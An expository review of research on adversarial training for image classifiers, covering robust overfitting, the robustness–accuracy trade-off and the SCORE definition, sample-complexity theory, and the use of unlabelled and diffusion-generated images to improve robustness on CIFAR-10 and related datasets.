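With ordinary training, models learned almost as much from the hardest images as from the easiest, so most of the hardest images' labels must be right. Adversarial training on the same hard images produced robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. These results strongly support the distinction Yinpeng Dong's group drew between a wrong label in the dataset and a label that is unsuitable under attack.

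Two further tests support the same conclusion. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images could reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on them, while one trained without them got 0%, so the images as a group meet the definition of memorisation above. When Lee and colleagues gave those images random labels, robust test accuracy stayed close to the baseline, but it fell steadily when they randomised the labels of the 5,000 easiest images.

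Their own remedy smooths each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. It raised PGD-AT's accuracy under A³ from 51.80% to 54.03%. Spreading the same average smoothing evenly over all images gave 51.99%, so the gain depends on which images have softer labels.

### Hard for which network?

Dong and colleagues described the hard examples as intrinsic to the dataset. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found that they also depend on the network. For each architecture, they trained 60 models using six methods and ten random seeds, then counted the CIFAR-10 training images that every model misclassified under attack at its peak. There were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for a ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a WRN-34-10. The Kendall coefficients showed that two networks can rank images in nearly the same order, but the networks can still differ greatly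 in how many images they can learn.

Lee and Chung then tested the effect of label confidence through distillation, in which a student network is trained on a teacher's predictions instead of one-hot labels. They compared two robust teachers, one whose predictions on the hard images were almost certain and one whose predictions were very uncertain. Averaged over five distillation methods, students of the confident teacher lost 7.23 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, while students of the uncertain teacher lost 0.53. Final AutoAttack accuracy was 40.68% for the confident teacher's students and 50.59% for the uncertain teacher's.

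So soft labels do not help if they are nearly one-hot for images the student cannot learn robustly. The two teachers also differed in other ways, but across a wider collection of teachers, uncertainty about hard images again predicted better students. The teachers' own robustness was negatively correlated with their students' robustness.

### Explanations without wrong labels

Other researchers explain robust overfitting without assuming that labels become wrong under attack. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists explanations based on the amount of data, network capacity and training stability. The Tsinghua group's next paper also considered over-smoothing.

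Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, also blame one-hot labels for robust overfitting, but for a different reason. Wheels help a network distinguish cars and trucks from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. But on a picture of a car, the wheels also raise the logit for "truck", which a one-hot label penalises. They argue that late in training, the network lowers its training loss by relying less on such shared features and more on those specific to one class, such as a car's roof.

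They measured how much the features supporting different classes overlapped. For a PreActResNet-18, the overlap score fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. With distillation, the overlap did not drop much. These are correlations, so the loss of shared features could be a result of memorisation rather than the cause of overfitting. Softer labels would help under either explanation, so we cannot tell which is right from the success of temporal ensembling.

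Wei, Guo and Wang also note that overfitting weakens again when ε is above 8/255, although the label-noise theory might predict that it would keep getting worse. In their results, accuracy fell by 5.3 points between the best checkpoint and the last at 8/255, but by only 3.2 points at 16/255. Peak accuracy was also much lower at 16/255, however, and the fall was a similar share of the peak in both cases (11% at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255), so this result gives little reason to reject the theory.

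Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, show that robust overfitting can happen even when every label is correct and the classes are well separated. Their proof starts with a classifier that is accurate on clean images but not robust, then makes it output the correct label everywhere in a small region around each training image. The resulting classifier has perfect robust training accuracy but remains vulnerable everywhere else. For N training images with D pixel values each, this takes roughly N × D additional parameters. In the worst case, a classifier that is robust on new images needs a number of parameters exponential in D.

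The TRADES network trained on random labels shows that adversarial training can find a solution of this kind, at least when there is nothing else to learn. But the exponential requirement applies to a specially constructed distribution, so it does not establish how large a network must be to handle real photographs.

The stability explanation uses the same term as the gradient theorem. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, asked how much a trained network changes when one training image is replaced. For a convex loss, they bounded the robust generalisation gap by

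$$\ell\Big(2\epsilon K+\frac{2\ell}{n}\Big)\sum_t\alpha_t$$

where ℓ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, n is the number of training images and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate at step t. The bound grows with ε and with longer training, as robust overfitting does, and early stopping keeps it small. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) continues this approach with training algorithms designed to be more stable.

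However, deep networks do not have convex losses, and an upper bound on the gap does not show that test accuracy must fall. The term 2εK also does not depend on the number of training images, whereas in practice robust overfitting largely disappears with enough generated images. Changing how the network trains has not removed robust overfitting so far. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), networks learned much faster with the newer Muon optimiser than with the usual ones in the first 15 epochs, but several runs still overfitted later, and the paper recommends early stopping.

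## Whether the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from a definition

Adversarial training makes a network worse at classifying ordinary images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 93.8% with ordinary training and 83.5% with PGD-AT. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of this drop to the way researchers define robust error. It proposes another definition and a training loss derived from it. The new loss raised clean accuracy by about two points and robustness slightly, but it does not implement the new definition, and a change in the TRADES weight β seems to explain much of the gain.

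### The dispute before 2022

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a classification task in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all of them has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

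An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, and the same classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is ±1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setting, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, however much training data it uses. The limit is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%. The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong and weak features disagree. These make up 5% of clean inputs, but the attacker can make 95% of inputs look like them. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier has to rely on the weak features for these inputs, and each point of clean accuracy it gains lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points.

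The toy example of Zhang and colleagues, in which labels alternate along a line, has the same property. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) is often cited on the same side, but its argument is different. It shows that, in linear regression, training on altered inputs can increase the ordinary error even when a perfect predictor exists and every altered input keeps its correct label.

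Suppose the true weights on two features are 1 and 0, and the original training data do not constrain either. The method chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0. Adding one correctly labelled example in which both features equal 1 forces the weights to sum to 1, and the smallest solution becomes 0.5 and 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If the variance of the second feature in the test inputs is more than three times that of the first, the ordinary error goes up. The conflict in this example comes from too little data combined with a preference for small weights, and is not inherent in the task.

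On the other side, Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, while attacks usually change each pixel value by at most 0.031. They defined a classifier that picks the class with the member nearest to the input. An attacked image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other, so the classifier is always right, with or without the attack.

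The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible member of each class, but a real one has only the training images, and a new cat photograph can be far from all of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distributions. Separation in a finite dataset is weak evidence that the distributions are separated, since 60,000 points in 3,072 dimensions can easily lie far apart. Yang and colleagues also had to set aside a few SVHN and ImageNet images, including duplicates with different labels.

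In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) objected more directly to the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, because its attacker can change the true label. In the example above, after the attacker shifts 10,000 weak features, a typical input is over three million times more likely to come from the other class, even if the strong feature still matches the original label. A classifier that changes its answer is therefore following the evidence.

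Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this kind of objection. They wrote that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's most accurate networks may rely on fragile features and will lose accuracy when trained not to use them. Yang and colleagues do not refute this, since their theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists for separated classes, but not that training will find it.

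### Which label the attacked image should have

Pang and colleagues focused on what robust training asks of a model. Let $p_d(y|x)$ be the true probability of label y for image x, and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the network's prediction. They wrote the usual robust error as

$$R_{\text{Mądry}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

where B(x) is the set of images the attacker may produce from x. The network's prediction at x′ has to match the true probabilities at x. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), changes one symbol:

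$$R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

Now the prediction at x′ has to match the true probabilities at x′. The attacker still looks for the point where the model's error is largest, but a model that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere has zero error.

In this example, two points are equally likely, and the attacker can move either one to the other. The true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at the first point and 0.6 at the second. The errors are in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

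| Model | "Cat" at the two points | Usual robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer at both | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.072 |
| True probabilities | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.269 | 0 |

Under the usual error, the attacker can compare the truth at one point with the prediction at the other. The true distribution therefore has an error of 0.269, more than four times that of the flat model, which has the lowest possible error under this definition. Pang and colleagues considered it a paradox that the true distribution is not optimally robust with respect to itself. They illustrated the effect with a small network trained on 60,000 one-dimensional examples. Its predictions were flatter than the truth under the usual error but followed the truth closely under SCORE.

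The usual error in Pang and colleagues' formula differs slightly from Mądry and colleagues' original because the attacker sees only the label's probabilities, not the label drawn for the image. Pang and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent for gradient-based training. In the example, the flat model is best under either version.

However, both models in the table predict "cat" at both points. Both have a clean accuracy of 75%, and no attack between these points changes either model's prediction. The flat model still makes the right decisions, although the usual error makes its probabilities wrong.

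### The constant C and overfitting

Nobody can train on SCORE directly, because the gradient for finding the worst x′ depends on how the true probabilities change from pixel to pixel. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this with a generative model, but the estimates were too noisy to use. Instead, they related SCORE to the usual error. Their first theorem replaces KL divergence with a true distance D, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality:

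$$\big|R^{D}_{\text{Mądry}}-C^{D}\big|\;\le\;R^{D}_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R^{D}_{\text{Mądry}}+C^{D}$$

$$C^{D}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}D\big(p_d(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_d(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

The constant C measures how much the true probabilities change within the attacker's reach. It depends on the data and the attack budget but not on the network. The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality. The distance between the true probabilities at x′ and the prediction at x′ is at most the sum of two distances, one between the true probabilities at x′ and those at x, and the other between the true probabilities at x and the prediction at x′. The first averages at most C, and the second at most the usual error.

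With the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences, the two points in the example are 0.6 apart, so C = 0.6. The true distribution has a usual error of 0.6 and a SCORE of 0. The flat model has a value of 0.3 for both. The lower bound is exact in both cases.

Lowering the usual error also lowers the upper bound on SCORE, which justifies training on that error. But the bound never drops below C. C is small when the true probabilities hardly change near an input, and the two definitions then nearly agree. If the probabilities change a lot, the definitions differ and the bound guarantees little.

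The lower bound led to an explanation of robust overfitting. SCORE can be zero only if the usual error equals C. Once training pushes the usual error below C, the lower bound starts to rise. In the example, going from the true distribution to the flat model halves the usual error and raises SCORE from 0 to 0.3. In the one-dimensional experiment, which used Euclidean distance, SCORE similarly fell for about 100 training steps, until the usual error reached C at about 0.12, and then rose while the usual error kept falling.

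Pang and colleagues offered this as an insight, not a conclusive explanation, and it fits the evidence on real images poorly. In their experiment, the usual error keeps improving and only SCORE gets worse, whereas the networks of Rice and colleagues got worse on test images by the usual measure. Another weakness is that C, like the stability bound, does not depend on the number of training images.

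The threshold could instead apply to the training loss. If a network fits its training labels more closely than the true probabilities would allow, it has begun to memorise them. This reading is close to the group's earlier account, which is based on one-hot labels and does not require a new definition of robustness.

Another theorem shows that, for small attack budgets and the ℓ1 distance, SCORE equals the ordinary error plus a penalty proportional to the gap between the gradient of the true class's real probability and the gradient of the network's prediction for it. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is why the gradients of robust networks tend to trace the shapes of objects, while those of ordinary networks look like noise.

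### Why squared error replaced KL divergence

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. With two classes, the divergence from a probability of 0.9 to one of 0.6 is 0.226, but the divergences from 0.9 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 0.6 add up to only 0.122. The first theorem therefore does not cover KL divergence, so Pang and colleagues looked for a loss that their theory could justify.

Models trained with a true distance as the loss performed poorly. Using PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with the ℓ1 distance reached at most 47.8% accuracy under PGD-10 across three learning rates, compared with 53.0% for KL divergence. The researchers therefore extended the theorem to increasing convex functions of a distance, such as its square. The model trained with squared error, $\|P-Q\|_2^2$, reached 54.6%.

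The choice between squared error and KL divergence came from the experiments, as the theory gives little reason to prefer squared error. For squared error, the extended theorem bounds the gap between SCORE and C by the square root of the loss. The same paper uses a standard inequality to derive a bound of the same form for KL divergence, with a factor of two inside the root.

Squared error also has the defect that motivated SCORE, because it still compares the prediction at x′ with the label at x. In the two-point example, the usual robust error measured this way is 0.045 for the flat model and 0.18 for the true distribution, so the flat model still has the lower error. TRADES with squared error and β = 4 would also give nearly flat predictions, about 0.76 and 0.74.

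The improvement more likely comes from how the two losses treat hard images. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero, so images that the network cannot learn can dominate the updates. Squared error between two probability distributions never exceeds 2. Pang and colleagues mention that the gradients of KL divergence may concentrate on unlearned examples. Experiments on label smoothing and on removing hard images also suggest that reducing the influence of hard images on training helps, but no experiment in these papers tested whether this explains the improvement.

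### What the new loss achieved

The table compares the two losses at ε = 8/255. The ResNet-18 figures are averages over five runs, with checkpoints chosen using separate validation images. The WRN models were also trained on a million images from a diffusion model, and their KL baselines come from a 2021 DeepMind study. The squared-error WRN models use TRADES with β = 4.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy, KL | Clean accuracy, squared error | AutoAttack, KL | AutoAttack, squared error |
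|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PGD-AT | 82.46% | 82.13% | 48.39% | 49.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.47% | 83.50% | 49.14% | 49.44% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 85.97% | 88.10% | 60.73% | 61.51% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 86.94% | 88.57% | 63.58% | 63.74% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.18% | 62.08% | 30.81% | 31.40% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.46% | 63.99% | 33.49% | 33.65% |

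The ResNet-18 results are the cleanest test of the loss. With PGD-AT, squared error raised robust accuracy by a point and lowered clean accuracy by a third of a point. With TRADES, it raised clean accuracy by two points, but the robust gain of 0.3 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.35. Squared error improved both methods without extra computation, though each loss used the learning rate that suited it. Capping the loss values at a threshold raised accuracy under AutoAttack by another 0.1 to 0.2 points. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains, because AutoAttack does not depend on the training loss.

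The larger models are harder to interpret because β changed too. Pang and colleagues ran the WRN-28-10 with squared error at five values of β, and reported these averages:

| β | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% |
| 5 | 87.19% | 61.05% |
| 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% |
| 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% |

At β = 6, the usual setting for TRADES, squared error is only 0.7 points better than the KL baseline on clean images and about equal under AutoAttack. Lowering β to 4 adds 1.3 points of clean accuracy. The average AutoAttack result at β = 4 is 0.4 points below the 61.51% in the main comparison, so about half of the gain in robust accuracy reported there may be luck. However, the DeepMind baseline trained for twice as many epochs, which may make the new loss look worse than it is.

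No experiment tested KL divergence with a low β on the same generated data. Yang and colleagues varied β with KL divergence, but on CIFAR-10 alone. Lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and reduced accuracy under PGD-10 by two points. With squared error and generated data, the same change raised clean accuracy by two points without reducing robustness. The difference could come from the loss, the extra images or the larger network.

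### What the definition can explain

Leaderboards measure how often a model's labels are right, not how accurate its probabilities are. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that SCORE does not change this measure if the most likely label is the same everywhere within the attacker's reach, and they assume that it is, as most research on adversarial examples does. They therefore object to the training loss, which goes beyond the reasonable requirement that the label stay the same and requires the probabilities to stay the same too.

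Suggala, Prasad and colleagues had already shown in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) that this excess need not reduce accuracy. They proved that minimising the ordinary loss plus the usual adversarial loss still gives a classifier with the best possible clean accuracy under two main conditions: no allowed perturbation changes an input's true most likely label, and the true label probabilities are not close to 50%. The result also assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function.

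The researchers tested this on two separated squares of points. In each square, 70% of the points had the same label, so the best possible error was 30%. A linear classifier trained on 100,000 examples kept this error as long as the attack was too small to reach the midline between the squares, but larger attacks could raise it.

If the second point in the earlier example had a true "cat" probability of 0.4, the two points would have different best labels. Minimising the usual error would give a probability of 0.65 at both points, so the model would predict "cat" everywhere and have 65% clean accuracy instead of 75%. The definition does cause a conflict here, and SCORE removes it. However, Pang and colleagues exclude this case when they say that the leaderboard measure stays the same.

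The definition therefore makes a loss of accuracy unavoidable only when a perturbation within the budget can change an image's most likely label, which may happen for a few images at the usual budget. If the most likely label stays the same, the usual robust error distorts an ideal model's probabilities without changing its decisions. The ten-point loss on CIFAR-10 must then come mostly from limited data, limited network capacity or imperfect training. Excessive smoothing could still make learning harder under those limits, which may be the best remaining argument for SCORE.

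Suggala and colleagues had also proposed a redefinition, four years before SCORE. They count a change as adversarial only if the model was right before it and a reference classifier, such as a person, gives the same label before and after it. They prove that no trade-off remains when the reference is the best possible classifier. SCORE applies the idea to whole probability distributions instead of single labels. It also allows B(x) to include any images with similar content, not just small changes to one image.

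The human reference solves a problem that SCORE leaves open. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data distribution. In their datasets of handwritten characters, some background pixels never vary, so an image has zero probability if an attacker changes them. The data then define no true label distribution at x′ for SCORE to use, but a person can still read the character.

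Both redefinitions also share an ideal solution with ordinary training, because a model that reproduces the true probabilities minimises the ordinary loss too. In practice, no model reproduces them exactly. Suggala and colleagues constructed classifiers whose ordinary error was within two percentage points of the best possible, yet an attacker could fool them on at least 95% of inputs. A definition that removes the conflict at the optimum may therefore be of little use for understanding networks that fall short of it.

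### Other definitions and the role of data

Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) instead separated robustness from accuracy in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*. In their framework, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. They regard the dispute as mostly conceptual, and link the two properties with a bound. If a classifier is 90% accurate, its answers stay the same under 95% of changes and the true labels stay the same under 98%, then its accuracy on changed inputs is at least 90 − 5 − 2 = 83%. Under this definition, robustness and accuracy are different goals but need not conflict.

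*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that no definition of adversarial risk is universally accepted, and gives conditions under which several definitions coincide. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) considers an attacker who does not know the outcome and chooses x′ to maximise the expected error. It still measures error by comparing the prediction at x′ with the outcome at x, as the usual definition does.

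Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains when training data are limited, and evidence from both sides of the older dispute supports this. Yang and colleagues' PGD-AT network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly, but its accuracy on clean test images was 16 points lower. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised TRADES's accuracy under the PGD-10 attack from 48.6% to 52.3% without reducing clean accuracy. With PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2% but did not improve accuracy under PGD-10.

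Stutz and colleagues created a dataset of letters in 1,000 fonts and found that adversarial training matched ordinary training's clean accuracy with 1.5 to 2 times as many images. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. Seemingly in contrast, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few images, especially on handwritten digits, and fell behind ordinary training only as the dataset grew. The gap could first open and then close as the dataset grows, because adversarial training helps when there is too little data even for the ordinary task, but needs more data than ordinary training to reach its best accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training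 data is critical.

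## Why robustness needs more data and how generated images supply it

A shortage of training data probably causes much of the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training, and it limits robustness even more. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT. The network fitted almost all of the attacked training images but correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of clean ones. Researchers later found extra data in web photographs and generated images. Although the generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier already had, its images gave about three-quarters of the gain from web photographs.

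### Ordinary and robust accuracy in a Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification. In their model, each input is a list of d numbers from one of two classes. One class is centred on a vector θ and the other on −θ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each number. The length of θ is √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. σ can be much larger, up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

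One example x with label y is enough to train a classifier that is accurate on unperturbed inputs. The classifier uses $w = yx$ as its weights and predicts the sign of $w^\top x'$ for a new input x′. Most of w is noise, but this noise is unrelated to the noise in x′, so their products largely cancel when summed over thousands of entries. The signal in each entry is small but always moves the score toward the correct label, so it accumulates over the sum.

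An attacker can move each entry of x′ by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. The noise in the weights no longer cancels, because the attacker picks the harmful direction for each entry separately. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n, and the attack becomes harmless once εσ/√n is small compared with the signal of 1. If σ grows like $d^{1/4}$, this takes

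$$n \approx C\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

examples for some constant C. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many are enough for a robust error of 1%. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55. For ImageNet photographs at 224×224 pixels, the square root is 388, seven times as large. The theorem does not specify C, so these square roots show how the number of examples needed grows with image size, but not the number itself. For example, suppose d = 3,072, every entry of θ is 1, σ = 4 and ε = 0.5. One training example then gives about 99.9% clean accuracy but only 2% robust accuracy. Four examples raise robust accuracy to about 74%, and eight raise it to 99%.

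Real images differ from this model in many ways. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, the images in a class are not spread evenly around their average, and one picture is not enough to learn CIFAR-10. The model's attack size is also relative to the class centres, so it does not correspond to 8/255. The dependence on dimension can disappear too, as it does in a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, where every entry is exactly +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each entry to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack smaller than 1, so robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Handwritten digits are mostly pure black or white, and a rounding step sharply reduced the data needed to learn them robustly.

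### Half a million photographs without labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, pointed out that robustness mainly requires predictions to stay the same when an image is changed slightly, which does not require knowing the true label. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is accurate enough to label new images. They proved that in the Gaussian model, all the additional examples can be unlabelled.

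Their method, robust self-training, first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images. This classifier assigns "pseudo-labels" to the unlabelled images, and a second network then trains on both sets with TRADES. The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that contains CIFAR-10. Most pictures in the collection fall outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for such pictures. They kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten classes and excluded any that closely resembled test images.

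A WRN-28-10 trained with these 500,000 images reached 62.5% robust accuracy under a tuned PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES model. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. Under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test, the two models later scored 59.53% and 53.08%, so most of the gain remained. An ordinary network trained on the same data without adversarial training had 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

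The house-number dataset SVHN has a large extra training set with true labels, which allowed a direct test of whether the labels matter. The attack here was PGD at ε = 4/255:

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

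True labels account for only 0.4 of the 11.1 points gained. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached the same conclusion on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled images gave.

### Images from a diffusion model

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. By then, generative models could produce convincing CIFAR-10 images, and DeepMind tried these as a replacement. The most useful generator was the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). To train it, one takes an image $x_0$, draws Gaussian noise z and mixes the two:

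$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so the image gradually disappears into noise. A network receives $x_t$ and t and learns to predict z. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise. At each of up to a thousand steps, it predicts the noise, removes a little of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

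In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues generated a million images, 100,000 per class, with a DDPM trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. The DDPM's images had no labels, so an ordinary classifier labelled them, as in robust self-training. Each training batch of 1,024 images was about 30% real and 70% generated. The table shows robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack combined with another targeted attack. All the models use TRADES and weight averaging. CutMix replaces part of one training image with a patch from another.

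| Added to the CIFAR-10 training set | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.44% | 57.17% |
| CutMix | 57.50% | 60.07% |
| One million DDPM images | 60.73% | 63.58% |
| DDPM images and CutMix | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 500,000 photographs from Tiny Images | 63.05% | 65.88% |

The generated images added more than six points on both networks. Half as many real photographs added more than eight, so new real photographs still help more than generated images.

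A follow-up by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used 100 million DDPM images and trained for five times as long. The WRN-70-16 reached 66.10% robust accuracy. A small ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, more than the WRN-70-16 had reached without generated data. Robust accuracy also rose by 4.1 points on SVHN with a million generated images, but by only 0.9 points on ImageNet with five million. A gain of 5.1 points on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, is less relevant here because the generator was trained on the full ImageNet, which contains images that TinyImageNet lacks.

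A Princeton-led group found much the same at about the same time. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) used DDPM images to raise the AutoAttack accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 53.1% to 60.6%. With images from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), accuracy was 52.5%, slightly below the original 53.1%. A ResNet-18 trained only on a million DDPM images reached 53.1% robust accuracy on real test images, compared with 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real images from which the DDPM had learned.

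### What a generator adds to its own training data

A generator draws only on its training images and random numbers, so a million samples contain no observations beyond the original 50,000. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) points out that the exact optimum of a diffusion model's training objective just reproduces the training images, so a perfectly trained model would be useless here. The network produces new images because it does not reach that optimum. How those images differ from the training images depends on the network's architecture and training, which amount to assumptions about what pictures look like.

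Xing, Song and Cheng, in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, a 2022 paper, showed how such assumptions can help. They analysed linear regression, where the best ordinary weights are $\theta_0$. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the best robust weights are

$$\theta_\epsilon = (I + \gamma_\epsilon\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

for some positive number $\gamma_\epsilon$ that depends on the attack. Suppose both ordinary weights are 1, the two features are independent with variances 4 and 0.25, and $\gamma_\epsilon$ is 0.5. The robust weights are then 0.89 and 0.33, because an attacker can easily disguise a feature that varies little. The robust model therefore depends on how the inputs are distributed, while the ordinary one depends only on how the outcome follows from them.

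If most pairs of features are known to be nearly uncorrelated, a generator built on that assumption can estimate Σ more accurately from the same data. Standard adversarial training cannot use the assumption directly, but it can benefit from it by training on the generated samples.

The same theory explains why ordinary training benefits less. Without attacks, a model trained on its own pseudo-labels only relearns its earlier predictions. In adversarial training, errors in the pseudo-labels matter less, and the additional inputs supply information that the robust model needs. However, these results are for linear and logistic models. Xing extended the analysis to two-layer networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* and found that they behaved much like a regularised linear model. These networks are still much simpler than a WRN-70-16 trained on images from a diffusion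 model.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a diffusion model contains useful structure. It used the model's internal features as an additional training signal for a robust classifier, which improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The features complemented the generated images, so the images alone do not convey everything useful that the diffusion model has learned.

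### Coverage between the training images

Generated images may also help by filling the gaps between real ones. Gowal and colleagues proved that training on generated images can make a network with unlimited capacity as robust as training on the true distribution would, if three conditions hold. The pseudo-labels must be correct on realistic images, the generator must not produce adversarial examples for the labelling network, and it must have some chance of sampling every region of realistic images. A network with limited capacity also needs a generator whose distribution matches the real one.

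To measure coverage, they took 10,000 samples from each generator and checked whether each sample's nearest neighbour, in the feature space of an image-recognition network, was a training image, a test image or another sample. Ideally, each type would account for a third of the neighbours. The last column shows robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10, which scored 54.44% without added images.

| Source of samples | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another sample | FID | Robust accuracy |
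|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 3.15 | 60.73% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| VDVAE (a variational autoencoder) | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| One Gaussian per class | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 117.62 | 55.37% |

DDPM samples were about as likely to be near a test image as a training image, so they were not simply copies of training images. Samples made by blending pairs of training images with mixup were closest to a training image 90% of the time and to a test image only 4% of the time. This measure ranks the generators in the same order as robust accuracy does, whereas FID ranks StyleGAN2 first.

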